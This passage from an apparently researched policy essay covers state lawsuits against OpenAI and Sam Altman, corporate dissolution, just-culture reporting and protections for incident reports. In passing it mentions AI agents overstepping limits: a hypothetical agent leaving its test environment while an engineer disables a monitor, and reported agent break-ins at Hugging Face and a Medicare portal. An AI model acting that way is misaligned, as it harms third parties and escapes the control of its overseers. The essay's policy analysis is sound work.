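OpenAI's first defence was to move the suit to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent the case back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop both OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails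 On OpenAI's Models*. The state court does not seem to have ruled yet.

Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices law and one under a law protecting children online, and reports that no court had ruled as of the next day. The state also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026).

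OpenAI's substantive arguments have so far defended the company more than Altman. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, quotes it as taking the states' concerns "seriously" and reports its statement that its models had repeatedly urged the people involved to seek help. Its defence against the states will probably resemble its arguments in a private suit over the Florida State shooting. In that suit, it contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on free speech, an argument that a widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

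The states' best claim against Altman personally is deception, because a chief executive decides what the company tells the public about safety and often speaks for it. Proving that he was careless about particular answers from ChatGPT would raise the problem of many hands again. The Texas petition opens with a remark attributed to Altman in 2015, that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies first. The remark suggests he had thought about the dangers, but it is weak evidence that he knew a specific statement about ChatGPT was false.

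Naming Altman mainly burdens him personally and draws publicity, since an injunction against a company generally binds its officers anyway. Klibanoff notes that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but elected prosecutors may be drawn to the most famous person in a company, just as others are drawn to the person who is easiest to convict.

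### Dissolving the company

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, would go further than fines. In an interview with Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, she calls "the power to dissolve corporations that engage in repeat lawbreaking" the strongest tool available. She thinks commentators have accepted too quickly that OpenAI acted without intent, and she wants investigators to subpoena its documents to find out who knew what, and when.

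A state attorney general can ask a judge to dissolve a company chartered in that state. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) calls this a rare remedy for severe and continual crime. Its example is Backpage, a classified ad site that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware had the company dissolved in 2018, after federal agents had seized its websites. *Quo Warranto* (Hall, 2026) argues that regulators and private lawsuits have failed to stop large companies from offending again. *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan, 2012) proposed that Congress let federal courts revoke the charters of companies repeatedly convicted of certain crimes.

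OpenAI would not qualify under Noonan's test because it has no such convictions. Teachout is right that a company's denial of intent should not end an investigation, but a court would need proof of repeated offences before dissolving the company.

Dissolving a laboratory would also mean selling its most valuable assets, its trained models, to pay creditors, and the buyer might take less care with them. Researchers would move to competitors, and customers who had built their systems on the models would have to start again. The threat is also hard to believe. Prosecutors who preferred a second agreement to trying Boeing are unlikely to ask a judge to close a trillion-dollar company. According to Progressive Charlestown's *Capital Punishment* (2019), states find it much easier to dissolve small firms, and North Dakota often banned misbehaving companies from other states. A ban on one activity,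 such as running agents on the live internet, seems a more plausible order against a laboratory.

### Does personal blame silence staff?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

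The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. The FAA waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

This is an early example of what safety specialists now call a just culture, in which staff can admit honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into American hospitals, separates three kinds of conduct. A laboratory might apply his scheme like this:

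- **Human error:** an engineer picks the wrong network setting. Managers should support the engineer and redesign the form.
- **At-risk behaviour:** staff skip log reviews because everybody does and nothing has gone wrong. Managers should coach them and remove the reasons for skipping.
- **Reckless behaviour:** an engineer turns off a monitor to meet a deadline, knowing that an agent has just left its test environment. Managers should discipline the engineer.

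Studies of reporting mostly support the claim that fear keeps people quiet. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report incidents, promised confidentiality and removed the threat of punishment. Reports to the air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Because the law changed several things, the whole increase can't be attributed to removing punishment, but controllers had clearly been leaving many incidents unreported.

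Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School found something similar in hospitals. In her 1996 study, nursing teams with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their members were more willing to talk about them. Adopting a policy is not enough, though. Marc Edwards surveyed American hospitals for a 2018 article and found that most had adopted just culture, but he found little sign that staff had become less afraid of blame.

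Nurses had some reason to fear punishment for their mistakes. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake at once, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. Her hospital faced no criminal charge. Nursing organisations warned that other nurses would now hide their errors.

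All of this evidence concerns people who do the work and see the mistakes, so it applies much less to executives, who rarely file incident reports. Punishing a chief executive for ignoring warnings might even encourage staff to give them, and the Staley fine punished an executive for threatening the reporting channel that safety depends on. But an executive who fears prosecution may press staff to keep quiet, so personal liability for executives needs to come with protection for the people below them. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees after the Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt that companies will provide that protection themselves.

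### When a company's reports become evidence

Punishing only the company would still discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily. Four days after Albanese announced the Medicare incident, Florida cited it in its request for an injunction against OpenAI, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Florida also cited the Hugging Face break-in and attempted hacks of American government websites. Lawyers at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that if it voluntarily emails one government about an incident, another government may use the email in a lawsuit.

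Corporate-culture liability could further discourage incident reporting, because a full set of reports is the best evidence of a tolerated practice. A laboratory that records 40 near misses gives prosecutors far more evidence than one that records none, even if it fixed all 40. Courts can reduce the problem by asking what managers did after each report, but they cannot remove it.

To counter this, the Australian review suggested protections like those in the 2024 Limited Use scheme. When a company hit by a cyber attack volunteers information to the government, agencies broadly cannot use that information to enforce civil or regulatory law against the company, and prosecutors cannot use it as evidence against the company in court. Investigators can still obtain the same facts by other means.

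That scheme protects victims, however, whereas a laboratory whose agent breaks into a portal has caused the incident. A closer comparison is the American pilot, who also confesses to a violation. Applying the aviation rules would mean protecting a laboratory only if it reported quickly, before anyone else found out, and if the intrusion was unintentional and did no serious damage. The Medicare report would probably not have qualified, because OpenAI waited at least four weeks.

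American medicine offers a precedent for protecting a laboratory's report while leaving its logs open to investigators. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to approved safety organisations. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the original medical records.

Protecting those who report violations probably works only if they also face a real threat of inspection or punishment. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined American factories that could report their own environmental violations in return for lower penalties. It found that factories were more likely to report if regulators had recently inspected or penalised them, and also if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. An AI laboratory that expects no one to examine its logs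 has little reason to seek immunity by reporting what is in them.
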